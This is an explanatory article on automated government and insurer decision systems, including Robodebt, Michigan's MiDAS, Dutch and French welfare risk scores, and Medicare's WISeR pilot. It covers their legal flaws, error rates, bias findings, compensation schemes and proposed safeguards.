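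Officials don't need perfect records to claim a debt. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), Federal Court judges Thawley, Hespe and Kennett considered a casual worker who had mistakenly reported his income after tax instead of before. His actual pay was known, but for some of it nobody could tell whether he had earned it in the fortnight he received it or the one before. The court upheld a debt of A$806.16, calculated by counting this money in the fortnight he received it. This is very different from spreading a year's wages over months when someone may have had no job, because the real payments were on record and the doubt was between two neighbouring fortnights.

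### Warnings and rulings that changed nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes these findings from the public inquiry.

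Recipients who appealed often won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not follow these rulings for other recipients or appeal them to a court that could settle the question. Carney said the department normally "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

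The government benefited from not appealing, because the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions and an appeal to its second level would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that this "shielded" the Department of Social Services "from the adverse publicity". Each successful claimant could get rid of one debt, but the software kept producing the same error for everyone else, and the next claimant's lawyer might not know about the earlier wins.

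Only a test case in the Federal Court stopped this. In November 2019, the government agreed to a declaration that the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* explains that the decision to raise the debt was legally irrational because the government had inferred steady earnings even though Amato's reports contradicted that. In May 2020, the government promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging. That July, it admitted in the class action that an average couldn't establish a debt without other evidence of steady income.

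### What Robodebt's victims received

The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the unpaid debts and refunded what it had collected. The 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people, or less than A$285 each. The sum was small because the settlement mostly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. Murphy thought the claims for distress were weak. He also thought there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

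The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and harm someone. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

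People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Others who faced such debts can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss that qualifies for compensation. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt materially contributed to someone's death. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026.

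Only the roughly 116,000 people who registered can receive compensation, and any money left over goes back to the government. The registration requirement is hard on people who may have moved, stopped opening official letters or never understood what the government had done to them.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) announced in March that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled officials helping to prepare the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints watchdog, in 2017. NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

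### Australia's unfinished reforms

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that departments bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. The *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted every recommendation, at least in principle.

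The legal framework still wasn't in place three years later. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises. In July 2026, the government listed the framework among its priorities for future work, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. An article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government is unlikely to support it because ministers are preparing their own safeguards.

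Other mismatches have since surfaced. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, had recorded 144 legal compliance issues by November 2025. In one, the education department's software used the wrong start dates for childcare subsidies. The largest involved income apportionment, an older method of calculating debts that is separate from Robodebt. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) reports that it may have affected about 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion.

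In December 2025, Parliament retrospectively made the old apportionment calculations lawful and set up a scheme to pay people affected. This has a practical justification, since many of the payslips needed to recalculate decades-old debts no longer exist. But a person who had correctly argued that the method was illegal can lose because the law changed later, and an agency has less reason to check its rule if it can ask Parliament to make the rule lawful afterwards. A fair law of this kind should at least preserve the claims of people who had already challenged their debts.

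### How MiDAS turned mismatched records into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and flagged differences. One method, similar to Robodebt's, spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income.

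Michigan's legal test for fraud required that the claimant had knowingly given false information or concealed something. A mismatch can't establish intent, because the employer may have reported the wrong dates or the claimant may have misunderstood a question. To establish intent, MiDAS sent people a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If someone didn't answer within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any employee examining the case.

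The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times their value and 12 percent interest. A person with $3,000 in disputed benefits could be billed $15,000 before interest. The agency collected by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages, and some victims learned of the accusation only when it took their money.

The best-known error rate comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 automated fraud findings, which concluded that about 93 percent did not involve fraud. A wider count in 2017 found an error rate of 85 percent across 40,195 automated findings. In another 22,589 cases where staff had played some part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake, but an honest overpayment isn't fraud, and the largest penalties were for fraud.

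Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. The legislature reduced the penalties and barred the agency from finding intentional fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. Before finding intentional fraud, an employee now has to examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted wilfully. This fixes the rule as well as the procedure, because the decision now includes wilfulness, the legal element that was missing.

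Two lawsuits tested whether victims could get more than a refund. One was *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), in which a federal appeals court allowed due process claims against agency officials to proceed because the law already clearly required proper notice and a chance to be heard before the state took people's property. That early ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable.

The other case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court held that the six-month period for giving notice of a claim began when the state took the money, not when it sent the fraud notice. In 2022 it held that people could sue the state for damages under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people. Many more had received automated fraud findings, so the class action addressed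 only a small part of the harm.

### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

A prediction about similar patients can replace the legal test, much as an averaged income can. Suppose a tool such as nH Predict estimates that Ruth, recovering from her hip surgery, will need 14 days in a nursing facility. If 14 days is the median for patients like her, about half of them will need longer. A plan that stopped paying on day 14 would cut off those patients too early, even if the tool had estimated the median accurately.

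A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. The rule applies to coverage from January 2024. Plans can write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must base them on published evidence and make them public. When deciding whether care is medically necessary, a plan must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

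CMS applied the rule to algorithms in a memo to insurers on 6 February 2024. A plan may use software to help with a decision, but it remains responsible for complying with the rule. An algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes. The memo covers Ruth's situation almost exactly. A plan can use a tool to predict her length of stay, but it can't end her care on that prediction alone. It has to reassess her and find that she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care. A plan also can't refuse a hospital admission on an algorithm's output alone.

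The word "alone" lets a plan argue that the prediction only assisted a clinician, and Ruth may be unable to tell whether the clinician would have chosen the same date without it. Her best evidence is the timing and her file. If her coverage ends on the predicted day and the notes record no change in what she can do, the plan will have a weak case that it assessed her individually.

In late 2024, CMS proposed additional rules on plans' use of AI, aimed mainly at discrimination, but it left them out of its final rule of April 2025. Plans must still base decisions on individual circumstances. That requirement protects most patients better than the proposed rules would have, because it also covers decisions made with a spreadsheet or by a nurse with a quota.

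### Testing a rule before launch

Before sending any letters, an agency or insurer can find many of these errors by running the software on past cases whose correct answers are known and checking whether the results match.

A lawyer and a programmer should first list every element of the legal test and, beside each one, the data the software uses to decide it. Such a list would have exposed flaws in both Robodebt and MiDAS before either system processed a case. For Robodebt, it would have shown that the law required income for each fortnight, while the software used a total for a longer period. For MiDAS, it would have shown either no data on intent or only that the person did not reply.

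Past decisions are as risky for testing a rule as for training a prediction tool, so it is better for experienced staff to decide each test case afresh from original documents, such as payslips and medical notes, without seeing the software's answer. The test set should also include tribunal rulings, especially those the agency lost, and invented cases with answers worked out by hand, like the shop assistant with 13 fortnights of wages, because a small sample may miss unusual situations.

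The hard cases can reveal faults, but the agency needs a random sample to estimate how common they are. If 300 random cases produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, by the common shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases. Among 433,000 people, a 1 percent error rate would mean more than 4,000 wrong debts. A much smaller sample can expose a very bad system. With MiDAS's 93 percent error rate, the chance that three randomly chosen fraud findings would all be correct is about 1 in 2,900.

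Testers should check the outcome, the amount and the reason, and should include people who never reply. A random error rate of 1 percent might be tolerable if appeals can correct the errors cheaply, but the agency should stop the launch after the first case in which the rule contradicts the statute, because everyone in that situation will get the same wrong answer.

The test has to be repeated when the law changes. Since 2022, Australian officials have had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments for repeatedly missing required tasks. Before then, cancellation was mandatory for people without a reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system kept cancelling payments automatically, which affected 964 people, and that the agencies' quality checks missed the error. Testing the system on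 two people with identical records of missed appointments, one of them newly homeless, would have exposed the error by showing whether it could treat them differently or refer them to an official who could.

The employment department later commissioned outside reviewers to compare that live system with the law. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how they studied the legislation, examined the software's logic and interviewed technical and policy staff. An agency can do all of this before launch, and it costs much less than a remediation programme.

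Someone outside the project team should have the authority to stop the launch if the rule doesn't match the legal test. Robodebt's designers knew of the legal objection in 2014, but the Cabinet proposal omitted it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that any legal advice on whether a scheme needs new legislation be attached to the budget proposal, so that the ministers approving the scheme can read it.

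## Contesting risk scores that select people for investigation

Robodebt and MiDAS produced demands for money, which people can appeal. Many fraud-detection systems instead give each recipient a risk score, and investigators start with the highest scores. Officials treat this selection as internal planning. If Daniel's state approves his benefits and then gives him a high score, he has no adverse decision to appeal, and the state probably hasn't told him about the score.

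The investigation can still be hard on Daniel. Officials may demand two years of payslips and bank statements, visit his home, or stop his food aid until they finish. In Sweden, the social insurance agency's fraud investigators can look through people's social media accounts, get information from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. If investigators find an overpayment, Daniel can appeal the debt, but the tribunal will consider whether he owes the money, not why the agency picked him. If they find nothing, he has no decision to appeal, and the agency may pick him again next year. Even a freeze on his payments may not count as a final decision that he can appeal.

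Since a 2016 reform, French public bodies have had to tell people when an algorithm helped make an individual decision about them, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without that notice has been void. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, complained in a written question that the family benefits offices still didn't seem to give the notice. The duty covers only decisions, so an agency that regards selection for investigation as a preliminary step can say that it owes no notice.

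### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, 2 percent of whom are committing fraud. It flags the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and they include half of the fraudsters.

| | Committing fraud | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Suppose 200 out of 10,000 people have committed fraud, and a risk score flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. The score is fairly good, since an agency that drew 1,000 names at random would expect to find only 20 fraudsters. Yet nine out of ten people it flags are innocent, because fraud is rare and even a small share of the 9,800 innocent people is a large number. The agency can truthfully say that it left 91 percent of innocent people alone, but an investigator who opens a flagged file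 should still expect to find no fraud in it.

Risk scores can also lead an agency to investigate innocent people in one group more often than in another. Suppose an agency investigates the 1,000 people its score flags among 10,000 recipients. An ethnic minority makes up 20 percent of recipients but 40 percent of those flagged. In both the minority and the rest of the recipients, 2 percent commit fraud and the score catches half of them. The agency then investigates 380 of the 1,960 innocent people in the minority, or 19 percent, and 520 of the 7,840 innocent people outside it, or 7 percent. People in the minority could not discover this disparity from their own files.

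CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note from France's national family benefits agency, reports that staff carried out 166,000 checks in 2024 on people whom a score had selected. They classed 7 percent of those cases as fraud. Many of the others involved honest mistakes, which the score is designed to find, so the remaining 93 percent were not all false alarms. But an investigator who treats a high score as evidence of dishonesty will usually be wrong.

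### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents can get an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the amount later. From 2013 the authority ran applications through a self-learning risk model and sent those with the highest scores to staff for a manual check. The staff were not told why a score was high.

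One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign parents living legally in the country had the same right to the allowance as Dutch parents, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Low income raised the score too, so the parents selected for checks were often those least able to cope if payments stopped.

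Many of the families worst affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lost their allowance regardless of their risk scores, because officials investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the allowance for the parents who used them. In a 2014 case in Eindhoven, officials did this to more than 200 families, many of them of Turkish origin. *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (NL Times, 2024), like many accounts, oversimplifies the scandal by attributing it to the algorithm.

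The repayment rule ruined people financially. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered 90 percent of it, and the mother could prove payments of only €9,800. A proportionate calculation would give her 90 percent of €9,800, or €8,820, so she would owe €180. Under the tax authority's rule, she would owe the full €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

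When parents tried to find out what they had done wrong, the tax authority gave some of them files with page after page blacked out. In some appeals it also withheld relevant documents from the judges. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the shortfall, and it later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long. These parents had formal decisions and a right of appeal, which most people with a high risk score do not have. They still lost, because the courts applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority and neither parents nor judges could see why the parents had come under suspicion.

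A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had failed the parents. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that his party won.

### Compensation for the Dutch parents

The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. According to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2025–26 session, each received €30,000 after a light initial assessment. Officials then reviewed each case in full to compensate parents for wrongful repayment demands and other harm. By the time of the answer, 97 percent had the result of that review, and the average award from the two stages was about €40,400. For 40,000 parents, that comes to at least €1.6 billion, excluding further damages, debt relief and administrative costs. NL Times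 reported that by February 2024 the government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million in parents' debts and arrears, including about €160 million paid to private creditors.

Parents who suffered greater losses can claim for additional damage. A February 2026 letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, said that some parents had been waiting a long time on these claims, and that the government aimed to finish financial compensation for all parents by the end of 2027. A progress report from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) also covers separate schemes for the parents' children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

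One reason for the delay is that someone has to decide whether the tax authority's demand for repayment caused a parent's later losses, such as a home or a job, which may have come years afterwards. Under rules sent to the Tweede Kamer in March 2026, the fixed-rate scheme doesn't automatically presume a link if the parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or if the tax authority quickly reversed the demand. It will now presume a link in some of these cases, for example if the authority stopped the allowance while the family was still using childcare. Previously, one compensation route decided such cases individually and another did not let these parents proceed at all.

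The government may also have paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who weren't really victims, despite warnings from officials. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports this from an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven insiders and internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, it is close to half of everyone the government recognised as victims. A quick flat payment was a reasonable response to families who had already waited years, but it overpaid people with small losses and left those with the largest losses waiting for a second procedure.

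### The SyRI and SCHUFA rulings

While the childcare cases were still going through the courts, a Dutch court struck down another scoring system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. If SyRI flagged someone, it produced a risk report that the authorities could keep for up to two years and use to start an investigation.

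In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, partly because people might adapt their behaviour to them. The court replied that without this information nobody could check whether the model was sound or whether it discriminated. People also couldn't know that SyRI had processed their data, since the law didn't require anyone to tell them. The court accepted that a risk report didn't change anyone's legal rights, but found that it significantly affected a person's private life. The government didn't appeal.

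The court struck down the SyRI law as a whole, which doesn't settle whether a person can contest their own score. The EU Court of Justice came closer to that question in December 2023, in a case about credit. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said the lender had made the decision.

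The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the scoring company could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain the score. *SCHUFA* therefore weakens the defence that a human made the final choice, because what matters is how much that person relied on the score.

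Applying this to welfare means accounting for two differences. A benefits agency usually both calculates and uses the score, so there isn't the same gap between two organizations. And a high score leads to an investigation, which is less obviously a significant effect than the refusal of a loan. A claimant would do best to show what the investigation involved. A brief check of records the agency already holds probably isn't significant, but a home visit or a month without rent money might well be.

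### Testing the models in Rotterdam, Sweden and Amsterdam

Outsiders can often find out how a score affects different groups if they can get the model or good data on its results. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city had disclosed the model, and the reporters also had the training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations. They ran fictional recipients through the model, changing one characteristic at a time, and found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. Some of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective remarks about a person's appearance or attitude. The past investigations weren't a representative sample of recipients, so the model had partly learned whom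 officials used to suspect.

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to disclose the model it used to check claims for benefits for parents caring for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained outcome data from a government inspectorate on about 6,000 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked roughly 1,000 of them at random. The analysis depended on this random group, which showed how common errors were among people the model had not selected. The reporters concluded in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others. Sweden's data protection authority then opened an inquiry, and the agency reportedly took the model out of use in 2025.

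Amsterdam tried to build a model without these faults, called Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to an investigator. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, an employee checked the applications it flagged, and the city had analysed it for bias by age, country of birth and nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city chose an explainable model over more opaque alternatives and brought in academics and consultants. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

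The first version of Smart Check, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence, until the errors fell more evenly. It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications over about three months in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project later that year.

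These details are public because the city disclosed several versions of the algorithm and data on real applicants to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, whose 2025 investigation the Pulitzer Center has republished. The pilot shows that a bias test on old cases isn't enough, because a correction for bias may not hold for the next applicants. One failed pilot in one city can't show that a fair model is impossible, and 1,600 applications are few for measuring differences between groups. Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model on a small scale, publishing the results and stopping.

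### The French family benefits score

The largest ongoing dispute is in France. Each month, CNAF's software scores every household between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that it has been overpaid. According to the 2024 court complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) has published in English, this affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children. CNAF introduced a new version in January 2026 and published its code.

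The new model looks for overpayments that total at least €600 and have lasted six months or more. CNAF built it from 12,000 randomly selected files, 18 percent of which contained such an overpayment. Because the files were selected at random, the model did not learn from past suspicion, as Rotterdam's did. CNAF also excluded nationality, sex, address, previous investigations and how often people contact their benefits office.

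The published odds ratios show how much each remaining characteristic matters. An odds ratio is how many times a characteristic multiplies the odds if everything else stays the same. Receiving more than €250 a month in the top-up for low-paid workers has a ratio of 2.7 in the older part of the model. It would raise a household's risk from 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, to about 23 percent. An income of at least twice the minimum wage has a ratio of 0.5 and would lower the same 10 percent risk to about 5 percent.

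One variable in the risk score can make people more likely to be investigated for correcting an error. Since March 2025, the income forms for two major benefits have come pre-filled with data from employers and public bodies, which recipients can correct. According to CNAF, the score rises by a factor of 2.9 if someone lowers the pre-filled income by an average of more than €150 a month on at least two quarterly forms and a specialist unit hasn't checked the corrections. Some people who do this are hiding income, but others, like Daniel, have someone else's wages on their record. CNAF could fix this problem by having the specialist unit check such corrections before they affect the score.

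Fifteen organizations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined later. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from the digital rights group leading the case, says that France's public ombudsman supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

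Much of the argument is about *SCHUFA*. CNAF says that a score isn't a decision, that only an administrative act could be one, and that inspectors choose whom to check. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants answer that EU law defines "decision" more broadly and that inspectors' choices largely follow the score. Inspectors don't see the score, but they work from a list sorted by it. According to minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee, which the claimants quote, inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 percent. CNAF pays about 13.8 million households, so the top 1 percent is about 138,000 households, not far below the 166,000 score-led checks in 2024. The claimants have the better argument on this point. Inspectors can depart from the list, for instance to plan a sensible route between homes, but the score seems to determine whether a household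 near the top is checked.

The discrimination claim is harder to judge. CNAF's internal study found that people on several means-tested benefits were overrepresented among the top 5 percent of scores. So were families who receive an allowance for a disabled child, even though the new model has no disability variable, presumably because other variables correlate with disability. CNAF responds that benefits that depend on income are the most prone to error, and that its model selects households with no income less often than a random draw would. That may justify some of the difference, but to know how much, a court would need to compare how often the model flags correctly paid people in each group.

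### Scores, tips and random checks

Agencies reply that they can't investigate everyone and have to choose somehow. CNAF says that the score selects fewer than 1 percent of its checks but finds 26 percent of its fraud cases. The first figure is low largely because more than nine in ten of CNAF's checks are automatic comparisons of data, which most people never notice. But the score selected 46 percent of the on-site checks, in which a sworn inspector visits people at home or interviews them at an office.

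The second figure does suggest that the score works. Staff classed 7 percent of score-led checks as fraud, compared with about 2 percent of all staff checks in 2024. But score-led checks include far more on-site inspections, which are more thorough, and this partly explains the difference. CNAF plans to compare the new model with a random draw and with checking the households that receive the most money, which would provide much better evidence than any it has offered so far.

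Police tips can be a worse way to select people for investigation than risk scores, because outsiders cannot test an officer's hunch for bias as they can a score. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that French police trigger several thousand benefit checks a year by naming people they suspect, without having to give reasons. Its examples include "yellow vest" protesters whom the police had arrested at a demonstration. In November 2026 the group asked the courts to strike down the agreements behind this practice.

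Random checks avoid both problems but find less fraud. In the example of 10,000 recipients, 1,000 random checks would find 20 fraudsters instead of 100, and put 980 innocent people through an investigation instead of 900. The case for random selection therefore rests on sharing the burden equally, not on sparing innocent people. A single mother on a low income shouldn't face inspectors every two years while her better-off neighbour never meets one. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would require random selection unless there were specific signs of fraud. In November 2025, CNAF's ethics committee heard that the agency would find it hard to avoid this debate, according to minutes from CNAF (2025).

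Agencies can also prevent the errors they are looking for. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that recipients now accept 96 percent of pre-filled income forms without changes, and the agency expects this to make many checks unnecessary. It plans to use some of the saved staff time for more checks selected by risk score.

### Making the selection contestable

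Notice has to come first, because people can't challenge a selection they don't know about. When an agency opens an investigation, it should tell the person that a score selected them, which facts raised the score most and how to correct them. If it finds nothing, it should tell them so in writing. Agencies can reasonably delay the notice if they have evidence of an organised fraud that it would disrupt. But their general objection that notice will help fraudsters is now weak, since CNAF has published every variable and weight in its current model and still uses it.

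The agency should also investigate a random comparison group every year. Without one, it can't know whether its score works better than random selection, or how many errors it misses among people it wouldn't otherwise investigate. The group has to be large, because at a 2 percent fraud rate 200 random files would contain only about four cases, while the 6,000 that CNAF checks each year would contain about 120. Inspectors shouldn't know which files were randomly selected, because they might search the others harder. The agency should then publish how often it found nothing wrong in each group.

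Ombudsmen and campaign groups need a way to bring a case based on those figures. Pi and colleagues found that such groups often step in when a harm is spread across many people and hard to trace to any one of them. The minority in the example suffered this kind of harm, since its innocent members were investigated almost three times as often as everyone else.

Finally, an agency shouldn't suspend payments on a score alone. Even a good score may be wrong about nine in ten of the people it flags, and few of them could go a month without the money. If an inspector finds evidence about the particular person, the agency can suspend payment in a written decision that sets out the evidence and allows an immediate appeal. This wouldn't protect serious fraud, because an agency that finds forged documents can stop paying at once. For example, a man imprisoned by a court in Nice in 2025 had used forged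 documents and stolen identities to claim an estimated €210,000 from 29 benefits offices.

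## Paying and supervising the contractors that review requests

Agencies and insurers often hire contractors to review requests, and the payment terms can affect how many requests the contractors refuse. A contractor that earns money only when it refuses a request has a reason to judge doubtful cases strictly. The agency or insurer has to notice and stop a contractor that becomes too strict.

The best-documented example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare that began in January 2026. CMS chose six technology companies, one each for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, to review requests for 13 kinds of service. It encourages the companies to use AI and pays them a share of what Medicare saves.

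The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee surgery for arthritis and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that these services have been a source of fraud and overuse, and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. That is a good reason to check them, but in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected the pilot to have only a modest effect in its first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, largely because their prices have risen, and prior authorization doesn't change prices. CMS has separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 percent without anyone having to review a patient's file.

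### From request to appeal

A clinic can ask the company for approval before treating the patient. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the company three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. Software can help with the review, but a clinician working for the company must review the request before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The clinic can then resubmit the request as often as it likes and, when resubmitting, can ask to speak to a reviewer with relevant expertise.

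None of this is a formal appeal. The right to appeal begins only after the clinic has performed the procedure, billed Medicare and had its claim denied. That denial is automatic if the company has refused the request.

Suppose Helen, a 70-year-old in Ohio with traditional Medicare, needs an injection for back pain, and the company refuses it. Before giving the injection, her doctor must give her a written notice that Medicare may not pay. If she signs the notice and has the injection, she generally has to pay for it when Medicare doesn't. Medicare will also deny claims for related services, so her bill may be larger than the price of the injection.

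Helen can take that risk and appeal afterward if she has savings. Otherwise she can't appeal, because Medicare has no claim to deny until she gets the injection. Her clinic can keep resubmitting the request, but only to the company that refused it. Ruth could appeal her Medicare Advantage plan's refusal before treatment and get an independent review if the plan upheld it. CMS could give Helen the same protection by treating the company's refusal as a decision she can appeal.

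The clinic can also treat Helen without asking first. Medicare then holds the claim while the company reviews it. The clinic has 45 days to send her records, and the company has three days to decide once it has them. This gets Helen her injection sooner, but the clinic may be unwilling to treat her without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

### How the companies earn their money

The company earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that qualifies, CMS takes the average amount Medicare pays for the service in that area, excluding the patient's share, and reduces it by the percentage of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The company gets 25 percent of what is left. If the average payment is $1,000 and Medicare was already denying 20 percent of claims, the company earns 25 percent of $800,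 or $200.

The company loses the payment if it approves a resubmission that the clinic sent within 120 days of the first decision, or if someone wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid, it takes the money back. CMS also gives each company a quality score based on measures such as speed and accuracy. It makes no reduction for a score of 85 percent or more, cuts the company's payments by 5 percent for a score from 60 to 84, and cuts them by 10 percent for anything lower.

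In a hypothetical example, a company issues 1,000 refusals worth $200 each. Patients or clinics appeal 10 percent of them and win 80 percent of those appeals. The company also gets the worst quality score.

| Step | Calculation | Company's remaining pay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 × $200 | $200,000 |
| Successful appeals | 80 × $200 = $16,000 lost | $184,000 |
| Quality cut | 10% of $184,000 = $18,400 lost | $165,600 |

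The company keeps about 83 percent of the money even though it lost most of the appeals and did as badly as possible on quality. Appeals cost it little because 900 of the 1,000 refusals were never appealed. Those 900 were probably wrong less often than the 100 that were appealed, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even 20 percent of the 900 were wrong, the company would keep $32,400 for 180 wrong refusals.

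A 10 percent appeal rate may also be too high an estimate for WISeR. It is close to the rate in Medicare Advantage, where patients can appeal before treatment, but under WISeR a provider has to perform the procedure before anyone can appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other safeguards discourage wrong refusals. The company covers the cost of reviewing every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS audits the company's decisions and can withhold payment or remove it from the pilot.

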